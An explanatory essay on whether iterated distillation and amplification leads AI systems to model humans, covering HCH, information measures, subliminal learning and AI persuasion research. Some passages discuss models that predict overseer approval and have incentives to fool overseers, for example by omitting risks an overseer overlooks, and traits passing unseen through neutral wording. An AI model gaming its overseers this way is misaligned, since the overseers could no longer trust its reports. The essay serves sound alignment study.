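# Does iterated distillation and amplification require modelling humans?

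## Iterated distillation and amplification, and what it means to model humans

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a scheme for training AI systems to do tasks that no person can do, or even judge, unaided. Paul Christiano devised it and worked on it at the AI company OpenAI. The scheme trains a model on answers from an expert, usually a person, who has several copies of the model as assistants. As the model learns to give such answers by itself, the expert gets better assistants and can answer harder questions, and the model then learns from those answers.

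Because a person sits at the centre of this loop, a question arises about whether the resulting system must contain a model of humans, meaning an internal representation of what people believe, want and approve of. AI safety researchers care about the answer mainly because a system that can predict people is better equipped to manipulate them. They have disagreed about it, partly because "modelling humans" can mean several things and partly because information about people can enter the system by more than one route.

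### One question, one round

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. A planner's judgment may be far from the best answer available. Trainers also can't simply wait to see which design works, because each new observation takes ten years.

In IDA, the question goes to the expert, H, who splits it into subquestions about which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what could go wrong with each. She gives each subquestion to a separate copy of the answerer, X, which is the model in training. Suppose the answers are that design A reaches more of the outer districts, that design B costs a fifth less, and that A's main tunnel passes through ground that floods. To choose between the designs, H must decide how much money a shorter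 walk for some residents is worth and how much flood risk the city should accept. Say she settles on B.

That was the amplification step. H and the copies of X together, written Amplify(H, X), answered the question better than a single copy would have. In the distillation step, the trainers use only the original question and the final verdict to train X to give the verdict directly. They do the same with many other questions. H then starts again with copies of the improved X, which can handle subquestions that were too hard for the earlier ones, such as forecasting how many people will ride each line.

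At first X answers at random, so its copies don't help H, and she can answer only the questions she could manage alone. X learns to answer those. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into pieces that X can handle, and X learns from her answers as they keep improving. Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, the human predictor H′, to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, so that she has less of this work to do.

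OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that for the method to work, a person must be able to break a piece of the task into smaller pieces. For example, she might divide the defence of a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. She must also be able to do very small pieces herself, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

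Even then, a round of amplification and distillation may not improve the model. In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Chi (2020) supposes that the model X starts with ability x, amplification raises it by a, and distillation, which is imperfect, lowers it by d. One round leaves X at x + a − d, so a round is worth running only if a exceeds d.

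AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, is closely related to the scheme. Its search through possible moves plays the part of H and the copies, and its network learns to predict the result of the search. But AlphaZero can use the rules of chess to determine who has won, while the scheme has no such external test for which transit design is better. Christiano and colleagues treat the objective as implicit in how H coordinates the copies, and they hope that X will learn H's value judgments along with her competence. So there is a clear reason to expect the finished model to contain some information about people.

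How strong a reason it is depends on the question. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, illustrate the same loop with 384 × 19, a toy example that nobody had implemented when they wrote. The expert splits it into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, the copies return 5,700 and 1,596, and the expert adds these to get 7,296. Replacing the expert with someone of quite different tastes may change the transit verdict but not this product. Another expert might well have preferred a different split, say 400 × 19 less 16 × 19, but an answerer trained only on questions and final answers gets no data about the split.

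### The idealised limit

Christiano calls what the loop would produce if it ran forever and lost nothing in distillation HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on.

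In symbols, HCH is an answerer X* for which X* = Amplify(H, X*). Letting the expert H consult X* produces the same answers X* already gives, so there is nothing left to distil. Written out in full, HCH is a tree of people. If each person asks three subquestions and the tree runs ten levels below the top, it holds 88,573 people, and every further level roughly triples the number. Running such a tree for each question is infeasible, so IDA tries to get a single model to approximate its answers.

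A commenter on the post, cousin_it, observed that a process defined this way probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh's policy on some question is to pass it to the machine unchanged and repeat its answer, then any answer satisfies the equation. One repair is to send a budget of further calls with each question and shrink it at every level, so that somebody at the bottom of the tree must answer without help.

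HCH consists entirely of people, but it specifies only which answers X should give and leaves open how X should arrive at them. IDA therefore does not aim at a model of people by definition. For example, the whole tree and a pocket calculator both return 7,296 for 384 × 19. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that a trained X may solve a task quite differently from the way the expert split it, using heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Whether X must model humans therefore depends on what it must contain to match the expert's answers, and her place in the loop does not settle that.

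### Degrees of human modelling

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) use "human models" to cover both models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, behaviour and approval, and models that imitate other parts of human thought or conduct. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate things, such as approving of whatever looks good in the time available. Human models, in their sense, capture the procedures. Their example is a model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to the description of an outcome.

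That is a strong case. Weaker ones deserve the name to some extent, and it helps to think in degrees.

A system may merely carry information about people. A keyboard's layout, for example, carries information about human hands but doesn't predict anything. If an answerer favours cheap transit over fast transit because H did, it carries information about H in much the same way, since someone could learn something about her from its answers.

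A system may also be able to predict people. Given a description of a new transit design, it can forecast whether H would approve, including cases where H would be wrong to approve. This requires more than a leaning, because the system must represent H's verdict separately from the merits of the design.

A system may also use such predictions to choose its output. Such an answerer recommends B because it predicts that H will like the sound of B. If H tends to overlook flooding, the answerer can leave flooding out of its report without penalty.

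A model might predict H's mistakes correctly whenever asked, yet not use that ability when it compares tunnels and fares. Finding that a model contains information about people therefore settles little on its own. We would also need to know what the information lets the model do, and whether the model does it.

### Counting what a system shares with people

For the weakest degree, information theory has a standard measure. The mutual information between two things is the amount by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Let M be some feature of the trained model, such as its answer to a test question, and let Y be some fact about a person, such as the answer she would give. Then

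I(M; Y) = Σ p(m, y) · log₂( p(m, y) / (p(m) · p(y)) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of values m and y. The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if M and Y had nothing to do with each other. If they are independent, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and they share nothing.

If this number were the only test, every competent physics program would count as modelling physicists. Suppose a ball rolls left or right, each with probability 1/2. A physicist works out the direction correctly, and so does a solver that started from the equations and has no data on any physicist. Their answers always agree, so "both left" and "both right" each have probability 1/2, where independence would give 1/4. The sum is ½ · log₂ 2 + ½ · log₂ 2 = 1 bit. But the two agree because both get the physics right, and the solver contains nothing about the physicist in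 particular.

The remedy is to ask how much M reveals about Y to somebody who already knows the physics. Write B for this background knowledge. Conditional mutual information is

I(M; Y | B) = Σ p(b) · Σ p(m, y | b) · log₂( p(m, y | b) / (p(m | b) · p(y | b)) )

where the inner sum runs over m and y and the outer one over b. Once B fixes that the ball goes left, both answers are certain, the fraction is 1, and the conditional mutual information is 0 bits.

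The physicist might also have a habit unrelated to physics. She writes either the full word or just its first letter, and beforehand each is equally likely. If a second solver learned from her written answers and copied the habit, her answers and the solver's share 2 bits, one for the direction and one for the style. Conditioning on the physics leaves 1 bit, which is information about her.

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant discussed the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgment that people use to audit those outputs. In a 2021 online discussion, Donald Hobson suggested conditioning this mutual information on physics and other background facts about the universe. Garrabrant had not meant plain mutual information to be the test of whether a system models humans.

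He had reason to be cautious, because the result depends heavily on what B includes. If B includes all of human psychology, almost no information about people in general is left to count. Mathematics raises a different problem. Since 384 × 19 is certain to be 7,296, a strict calculation finds no uncertainty about anybody's answer to reduce, so a multiplier shares zero bits with a mathematician who gets the same result. Garrabrant thought the right concept might not exist yet, and provisionally called it "logical mutual information". Conditional mutual information is still the best simple statement of the idea, but it measures only the information a system carries, not whether the system can predict anyone or acts on its predictions.

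### Feedback on results and feedback on process

How much human information reaches a model depends in part on what its trainers reward. Result feedback is a training signal that depends only on the final output, while process feedback depends on how the system reached it.

Ought (2022), a non-profit research organisation that favours process feedback, gives the example of an AI that advises on business decisions such as trades, product launches and hiring. Trainers who rely on results let the adviser make decisions and reinforce the ones that made money. Process-based training doesn't use the returns, and instead teaches the adviser to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help her examine the case thoroughly. Ought also describes a mixed design, in which the adviser imitates human choices but an opaque predictor of long-term returns picks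 among options that look about equally good beforehand.

The returns would be the same whoever was supervising, although they do depend on customers, since a product launch succeeds only if people buy the product. A supervisor's assessment, by contrast, depends on which arguments she finds convincing, what she thinks to check, and which risks make her nervous. An adviser that learns from her assessments will tend to pick up some of this, because it helps to predict them.

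IDA belongs towards the process end, although in the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, X itself receives only questions and finished answers, and nobody grades its inner workings. But those answers have no external check either. They are only as good as the expert's splitting of questions and combining of answers, and H′ trains on each of her steps. Christiano's preferred form of distillation, described in a comment that Chi reproduces, goes further by training a model to take the actions its overseer would approve of. The overseer is a person with AI helpers, because an unaided person would not understand what the model was doing. The model's training target is then the overseer's approval, with everything that goes into it.

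### How the question arose

Christiano and colleagues proposed IDA partly to avoid modelling people, since it does not require its designers to specify a model of human cognition. They contrasted it with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes what people do and infers their goals. To exceed human ability this way, the system needs a model of human cognition good enough to predict what people would prefer if their cognitive limits were relaxed. Such a model would be extremely complex, and observation could never show which candidate model was correct, because nobody observes the ground truth about human preferences.

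Kumar and Garrabrant nevertheless put IDA on a list of approaches that have human modelling built into the basic setup. The list also includes debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to serve a person's goals while still learning what they are. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because training may produce a model of people even if designers never write one down. Kumar and Garrabrant also noted that some of the technical results might carry over to a setup without human modelling if a purely algorithmic source replaced the human feedback. The 2018 experiments had used such a source, a hand-coded program in the role of H.

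*Thoughts on Human Models* also uses the design of a city's transit system as an example, and points out that a system for human use is hard even to specify without modelling humans. This makes transit a poor test case. If an IDA system for designing transit turned out to contain a lot of knowledge about people, it would be hard to tell whether that knowledge came from the training loop or the task. The two sources are much easier to tell apart when the task is in physics.

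Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Rohin Shah, of DeepMind, took up the physics case in the 2021 discussion. Shah proposed rating systems from 0 to 10 on how much they model humans. He claimed that a system's rating depends mainly on what its makers are trying to get it to do, and less on where the feedback comes from. IDA is a way of supplying feedback, so one could use it to build an extremely capable physics system that knows little about people.

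Garrabrant granted that people might have access to some general core of decision-making that is not specific to humans and that they cannot write down as code. If the experts only applied that core, a model could learn from them without learning about them. But IDA also requires the expert to oversee the work, whatever the task, and he thought that oversight would capture the richness of being human even where the task avoided it.

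Shah restated the objection in terms of results and process, and accepted it. Later in the conversation, he said he had started with a stronger claim because he had not appreciated that feedback on process requires more shared information with humans. He maintained the point about tasks, and he expected process feedback to add a lot of this information in physics and a negligible amount in sales or marketing. The restated objection also depends on the conjecture, which he described as an empirical matter, that there is no correct, human-independent way to give feedback on process. If there is one, experts could apply it and the answerer could learn it while learning very little about the experts.

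## What the training loop copies from its expert

What an answerer can learn about its expert depends on which of the expert's choices it trains on. In Christiano and colleagues' 2018 implementation, the answerer trains on few of them, because only the human predictor, H′, trains on the expert's individual steps.

### The four processes

The implementation runs four processes at once. The first records the expert at work. It draws a question Q, H proposes a subquestion Q₁, and a copy of X returns a subanswer A₁. H reads this before proposing the next subquestion. After a fixed number n of them, H gives a final answer A, and the process stores the whole transcript:

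τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₙ, Aₙ, A)

The second process trains H′ on the transcripts to predict H's part in them, which includes the subquestions and the final answer but not the subanswers, which come from X. The third process repeats the first with H′ in H's place and keeps only the pair (Q, A). The fourth trains X on these pairs.

All four processes have to keep running because X keeps changing. If H′ is trained only on how H responds to the random subanswers of an untrained X, it has no examples of what H does with sensible ones.

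H′ is therefore a model of the expert by construction. If H is a person, H′ is a human model in a fairly strong sense, since it is trained only to predict what she will ask next and conclude. This is true for any subject matter. Even a system for pure physics would contain, at least during training, a model of how some physicist breaks up physics problems.

Developers can choose whether the finished system still contains H′. X can answer by itself, so they can delete H′ once training ends. But Evans and colleagues also consider running the amplification step after training, so that hard questions get more computation, and then H′ has to stay. They point out that splitting a question, combining subanswers and answering directly all turn one sequence of symbols into another, so a single network can learn all three, which leaves no separate H′ to delete. The 2018 system keeps X and H′ separate,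 which makes it easier to work out what X learns, but an IDA system need not do so.

X learns from the expert only through the pairs (Q, A), so it doesn't have to split questions the way the expert does. Christiano and colleagues think the method needs this flexibility because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be very inefficient.

### Experiments with a program as the expert

Christiano and colleagues tried the scheme on five small algorithmic tasks. A hand-coded program played H in all of them.

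| Task | What X has to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after k rounds of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label of the tree that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance from one point in a network to another | 24,000 |
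| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

The program can split each kind of question and combine the results. It can also look up single facts, such as whether two points are directly linked, and get the correct answer immediately. It sends all harder questions to X.

For comparison, the researchers trained networks by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers. With amplification, X learned the tasks without those answers, but it needed modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. The extra computation goes into the labels, which H′ and X have to produce before X can learn from them. Each label takes 3 to 10 calls to both models, but X trains on it about ten times, so the computation only doubles.

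Amplification takes much less of the expert's time than supervised learning. Supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers, far too many for an outside expert to supply. Amplification took at most tens of thousands of expert examples, which is at least four hundred times fewer. X needed no less data, but H′ and the copies of X generated all of its labels. X therefore learns about H only through H′, so if H has a habit that H′ fails to pick up, X won't learn it either.

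A program served as H throughout, so IDA needs an expert, but not necessarily a human one. People wrote that program, though, and chose how it splits questions.

It would be a mistake to lean too heavily on this result, though.

The experiments rest on several simplifications, which Christiano and colleagues list. They give no evidence on whether people can break interesting real-world questions into subquestions, or whether a model could learn to do this in the messy way people would. Every task has a direct algorithmic solution, which OpenAI says the researchers pretended not to know. The model X learned by imitating answers, but many important applications would probably need a learned reward. The training questions already covered the subquestions that the expert H would ask, whereas in a realistic setting the designers would have to construct such a set.

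Programs can fill the expert's role only in some fields. Evans and colleagues note that nobody can write down the procedure for splitting common-sense reasoning problems, so the data has to come from people. Where a program can solve the whole problem efficiently, a network trained on its steps is unlikely to do better. A program is useful as the expert when it splits problems correctly but is too slow for large ones, because a network might learn a shortcut. Evans and colleagues could not say what such a program would look like for advanced mathematics problems in ordinary language.

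Christiano and colleagues expected that on realistic tasks, modelling H might require a high-quality language model. Such an H′ would already have learned a great deal about people from human text before it was trained on any transcripts.

### Three experts on one problem

The permutation task shows what each model copies from the expert. It can be pictured as 64 numbered boxes, each containing a slip with the number of a box, with no number repeated. σ(x) is the number in box x, and σᵏ(x) is the box reached from x by following k slips in a row. If box 3 leads to 9, 9 to 27, 27 to 14, 14 to 50, and 50 back to 3, then following five slips from box 3 leads back to it. Following 60 slips does too, and the remaining four lead to box 50, so σ⁶⁴(3) = 50.

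(The questions in the experiments went up to the 63rd power. Using the 64th makes the arithmetic neater.)

One expert works by halving, as the program in the experiments did. To follow 64 slips, this expert asks where 32 slips lead, and then where 32 more lead from there. After six levels of splitting, only single look-ups remain. Another expert asks where 63 slips lead and then looks up one more, which takes 63 levels.

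| | Halving expert | Stepping expert |
|---|---|---|
| Question | σ⁶⁴(3) | σ⁶⁴(3) |
| First subquestion and subanswer | σ³²(3) = 27 | σ⁶³(3) = 14 |
| Second subquestion and subanswer | σ³²(27) = 50 | σ(14) = 50 |
| Final answer | 50 | 50 |

H′ trains on whole columns of this table, and the first subquestion in a column is enough to identify the expert. X trains on only the top and bottom rows, which are the same for both experts. If each expert was equally likely beforehand, the transcript provides 1 bit of information about which one taught the model, while the label provides none.

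Now suppose the expert halves the power but never follows the one slip left over when the power is odd. For σ³(x), this expert follows two slips. For σ⁷(x), the expert asks twice for the third power, and copies of X that have learned from earlier answers follow two slips each time, making four. The loss grows with each level, and by the 63rd power the system follows only 32 slips. It returns box 27 for σ⁶³(3), when the correct answer is 14.

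X learns the forgetful expert's mistake because the training loop has no answer key to correct it. In effect, X learns to round every power down to the nearest power of two. It still gets σ⁶⁴(3) right, so testing only that question would not distinguish the forgetful expert from the other two.

The forgetful expert's X carries information about its expert, but it doesn't necessarily represent the expert as someone who makes mistakes. The 2018 system wrote powers in binary, so X can round down to a power of two by ignoring every digit after the first. This would fit its labels perfectly without X also representing the correct answer.

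A model that can already do the task may learn something much closer to a model of a person. EleutherAI, a research group, considers a capable model trained on flawed human supervision. Ideally, the model would learn the intended task and ignore the flaws, but in principle it could predict its training data better by also modelling the supervisors' inaccuracies. It would then represent both the right answer and the expert's answer.

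Scattered mistakes are less of a worry. Richard Möhn's *Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* examines overseer failures in the 2018 system and reports that X learned to be more reliable than the amplified system training it. A likely explanation is that irregular errors give X no pattern to learn, so the correct answer remains its best prediction. Möhn used little data and short training runs, and said that his experiments yielded few insights. The forgetful expert's error, by contrast, follows a rule that X can learn.

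### When labels carry information about the expert

Answer labels reveal something about a competent expert only on questions that another competent expert would have answered differently. If the expert is incompetent, the labels also reveal the mistakes that expert makes regularly.

This follows from a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality. Let E be the identity of the expert, L the set of labels, and W the trained X. If the expert can influence X only through the labels, then

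I(W; E) ≤ I(L; E)

so X can't contain more information about the expert than the labels did. If every expert under consideration would have produced the same labels, the right-hand side is 0, and more training or a larger network won't change that.

The relevant competence is that of the expert and the copies together, which takes time to develop. The halving expert can square and cube without help from X. Each later round roughly doubles the powers it can reach, so it reaches the 64th power in round six, when the stepping expert has reached only the 7th. The two experts therefore produce quite different labels for σ⁶⁴(3) for most of training, and the labels agree only once both systems have learned the task.

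The choice of training questions could also give X information about the expert's method. The training set has to cover the subquestions that the expert asks, and different experts ask different ones. For the permutation task, Christiano and colleagues gave equal weight to five ranges of powers (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63). This suits an expert who halves the power, since each split moves down exactly one range. Training X on this mix would have given it slight evidence of the halving method, even though no label described the method.

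X also learned a convention that came more clearly from its expert, the program H. H returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, and X was trained to predict that question mark. Another competent program might have guessed or left a blank, because nothing about permutations determines how to report that an answer is unknown.

The transit example has many such places, since two excellent planners can agree on every forecast and still make different value judgments. X is supposed to learn those judgments, so in this example the training is partly meant to give X information about the expert.

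### Wording and style

Experts can differ in many more ways when they answer in free text. A choice between two designs carries at most 1 bit. If an expert gives the same verdict in a hundred words of prose, and two phrasings would work equally well at each of twenty points, her wording can carry up to another 20 bits. Competent experts will not all choose the same phrasings. Training penalises X for every word it fails to predict, so an X that has learned an expert's phrasing scores better than one that has learned only her verdicts.

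Wording can also carry traits that no reader would notice in it. In subliminal learning, a student language model picks up a trait from a teacher model by training on data the teacher generated, even though the data has nothing to do with the trait. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether this works when only the phrasing can vary. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They discarded paraphrases that didn't preserve the meaning, and compared students of this teacher with students of a teacher without that instruction.

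Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins as their favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, only two or three points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the effect fell only to 18.1 points. A keyword search for dolphins would not flag the first dataset, and a reader would probably expect the second to have the opposite effect.

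These results fit the rule about labels. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the trait passes through the tokens (words or pieces of words) where teacher and student would make different predictions. When Schrodi and colleagues left those tokens out of the training, the effect vanished.

How much this matters for IDA is uncertain. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in their experiments. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the network, a common way to save computation known as LoRA, but disappeared when they trained all of the network's weights. It also tended to weaken or disappear when the instructions at the top of the prompt differed between training and testing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student can also become more likely to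 show traits related to the teacher's.

The teachers in these studies were also language models, not people. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, which a human expert and X don't. But H′ writes the final answers that X learns from. If developers build H′ and X from the same language model, a preference that H′ learned from the expert might reach X through wording that looks neutral. Nobody appears to have tested this.

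### Training on a reward instead of an answer

In the training described so far, X imitates the amplified system's answers. Christiano and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a closely related method called approval-based amplification, in which X learns to produce answers that the expert and her copies of X approve of.

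One reason to use a rater's scores is that imitation can go wrong when the learner can't match the expert exactly. Christiano gives an example in *Against mimicry*. A person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, but the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot always stacks the blocks slowly, it never matches the person, whereas if it always knocks them over, it matches the person 5% of the time. The best imitator by this measure therefore copies only the person's failures. A rater could instead give the slow but successful robot a high score.

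Using a reward also changes what X can learn about the expert. An imitation label contains only the answer that the expert and her assistants reached, while a score reflects the expert's reaction to whatever X submitted, including answers that no person would have written. For permutations, the scores add nothing to what X learns about the expert, because any competent judge accepts 50 and rejects 27.

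For transit designs, the expert's scores may add a lot to what their own reports show. Suppose two planners would write much the same report in favour of design B, but one of them is easily swayed by a confident tone. Neither planner writes that way, so the difference would only appear in their scores once X tried a confident report. The rule about labels therefore still holds, but it now applies to scores, and to every answer that X might try. The reward function is also a second model of the expert's judgment, alongside H′.

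Training on approval instead of imitation also changes the idealised limit. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, the tree made up entirely of people. Hubinger shows that approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models that maximise the approval of those below them. He thinks it would be hard to guarantee much about such a tree, because the models have a direct incentive to fool people into approving. But the models might also find good ideas that no person would have come up with, since people are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one.

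Hubinger describes one way to get HCH back, in which the expert decides on her own answer before she sees X's and then scores X's answer only by how close it comes to hers. In theory this turns approval back into imitation, but she still has to read X's answer to score it, and a persuasive answer could change her mind about what counts as close.

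## What the task requires a system to know about people

Answer labels carry information about an expert only when other competent experts would have answered differently. How often that happens depends on the task. Any two competent people agree on 384 × 19, but two copywriters given the same brief for a car ad will hardly ever write the same ad.

Rohin Shah's first claim in the 2021 discussion, that the task matters more than the source of feedback, rests on a similar thought. He placed tasks on a scale because he expected a yes-or-no classification to produce too many false statements. Physics and engineering are low on the scale, and sales and marketing are high. He thought this held for a physics system built with IDA. He would probably have said the same of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning on a bounded physics task, though he had thought less about it. He put no task at exactly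 zero, since a system needs some information about human preferences to do anything its makers like.

A scale from 0 to 10 is of little use, though, without some way to place a task on it.

### Changing the people

One way to test whether a task requires information about people is to imagine a population with different tastes, beliefs and habits, while keeping facts about the domain the same, such as the laws of physics, the axioms of arithmetic or the ground under a city. If the correct output would change, the task requires information about people. Otherwise, a system could in principle do the task perfectly without any.

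The quantity involved is a conditional mutual information, which measures what one thing reveals about another to somebody who already knows a third. Let C be the correct output, P the facts about people, and D the facts about the domain, including the statement of the task. Writing U for uncertainty in bits,

I(C; P | D) = U(C | D) − U(C | D, P)

Here U(C | D) is how uncertain someone would be about the correct output if they knew only the domain, and U(C | D, P) is how uncertain they would be if they also knew about the people.

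Suppose engineers have settled everything physical about the two transit designs. Design A gives shorter walks and design B gives lower fares. If half of the populations we can imagine would prefer A and half would prefer B, an engineer who knows nothing about the residents has 1 bit of uncertainty about which design they would prefer. Learning their preference removes that uncertainty, so the task requires 1 bit of information about people. If nine in ten populations would prefer B, the task requires 0.47 bits, and if all of them would, it requires 0.

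The result therefore depends on how varied the imagined populations are. Almost everybody dislikes standing in the rain, so a narrow range of populations would make this dislike look like a fact about bus shelters. It counts as a fact about people only if the range includes populations that enjoy getting wet.

When a task has more than one correct output, C should be the whole set of them. The set of valid proofs of a theorem is the same for any population, but the set of proofs that a first-year student can follow is not. P also has to leave out the human body, because knowing human biology is little help in predicting what anybody believes or wants. Drug design, for example, depends on human biology because a drug must fit human proteins.

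| Task | What matters in the domain | Facts about people that would change the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Axioms and rules of inference | None, unless people have to follow the proof |
| Protein structure prediction | Chemistry and the protein's sequence | None |
| City transit design | Terrain, distances and construction methods | Where residents travel, and how they weigh cost, time and risk |
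| Explaining a subject to a learner | The subject | What the learner already believes, and what confuses them |
| Film-making | Light, sound and running time | What audiences can follow, and what they enjoy or find offensive |
| Persuasion | The evidence on the issue | What listeners believe and value, and what changes their minds |

A perfect system would need to know these things. A trained system may know far more about people than its task requires. It may also do well while knowing less, and the research on persuasion suggests that this happens.

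### AlphaFold

Garrabrant asked whether an AI system could do superhuman work in science and engineering without humans. Shah thought it almost certainly could, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold learned from structures measured in laboratories and from the sequences of related proteins. How a protein folds doesn't depend on what people think, so given the sequence, the correct output contains no information about people.

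Such a system still contains traces of people. Laboratories had reasons for choosing which proteins to measure, such as an interest in a disease. If a model predicts those proteins more accurately than others, its pattern of errors contains some information about biologists, but the model can't predict what a biologist would say.

But AlphaFold does only one narrow task. Shah would have bet that developers couldn't train a system to reason well about science in general without having it learn from people. He thought they would otherwise need something like an evolutionary search to discover general reasoning, and that copying it from humans would be far easier. Garrabrant was less sure that people have so much to teach. He thought developers could use what people know about how decisions should ideally be made without giving the system much information about how people actually make them.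 A system may therefore need to know almost nothing about people to do physics, but still find physics hard to learn without them.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is at the other end of the scale, because succeeding means changing somebody's mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust, which makes nine facts, and the target doesn't know four of them. Two particular facts would win the target over to the persuader's proposal, but if the target learned everything, it would prefer a different one. The persuader therefore has to reveal some facts and hold back others, and the right choice depends on what the target knows and values.

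There are 126 ways to choose the four missing facts. If the target can like, dislike or be indifferent to each of the three effects, there are 27 possible sets of values. A persuader who knows neither the missing facts nor the values faces up to 3,402 combinations, and identifying the right one takes just under 12 bits of information about the target. This is an upper limit, because the rules of the game exclude some combinations and the persuader doesn't need to distinguish between all the rest.

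Moore and colleagues gave the game to o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts. o3 excelled when it could see what the bot knew and valued, but did no better than chance when it had to find out through conversation. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. Yet when the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, and the difference was significant when it could see what the targets knew and valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded through rhetoric, which has no effect on the bot. Newer models may be better at finding out what a target thinks, but these results already show that a system can persuade people well even if it is poor at working out what a target believes.

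Larger experiments also found that facts about the individual add little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for political positions in conversations with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. In some conditions, the researchers personalised the model, for example by telling it the participant's initial opinion and reasons, or by training it on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average. A prompt to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while prompts based on moral reframing and on deep canvassing, a style of extended personal conversation, did worse than the plain instruction.

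This comparison understates the value of knowing the listener, because even a model without the extra data could read what the participant wrote during the conversation. Modelling listeners in general also clearly helped. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's belief. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change. This added 2.32 points for the open-source models, but only 0.63 for models that AI companies had already trained extensively. The second model is a human model in a strong sense, because it predicts people's reactions and the system uses those predictions to choose its output.

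*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations, comparing AI with human persuaders. AI changed opinions on British policy by 8.2 points more than ordinary participants did, 5.6 more than the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. It also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare.

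This advantage seems to come mostly from volume. The AI wrote 294-word replies in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54-word replies in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the limits on length and speed may have affected the AI's persuasiveness in other ways too. But human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

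The same group has found that changing an opinion and prompting an action may require different knowledge. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI persuasion raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were correlated. For the last of the four experiments against human persuaders, they therefore used a different prompt, telling the AI to explain what individual donations achieve. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 6.6 pence.

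The AI's effect also shrank with time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy. About 4.5 months after the donation experiment, they could detect no effect on a new donation. The persuaders were also strangers, so these experiments don't measure how much it would help to know the listener as well as a friend or family doctor does.

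Even so, the results don't show that persuasion, like physics, requires no knowledge of people. Presenting many facts works because of general traits of the people reading them. It would fail in a population that checked every claim or stopped reading after two sentences. These participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied.

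But general facts about people can be short to state. An instruction to supply plenty of evidence fits in one line of a prompt, even if it took thousands of conversations to establish that it works. Researchers wrote that instruction into the prompt, so the AI didn't have to discover it. The experiments also can't show how a system ignorant of people would perform, because every model in them had already learned from a huge amount of human writing.

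### What a task statement reveals

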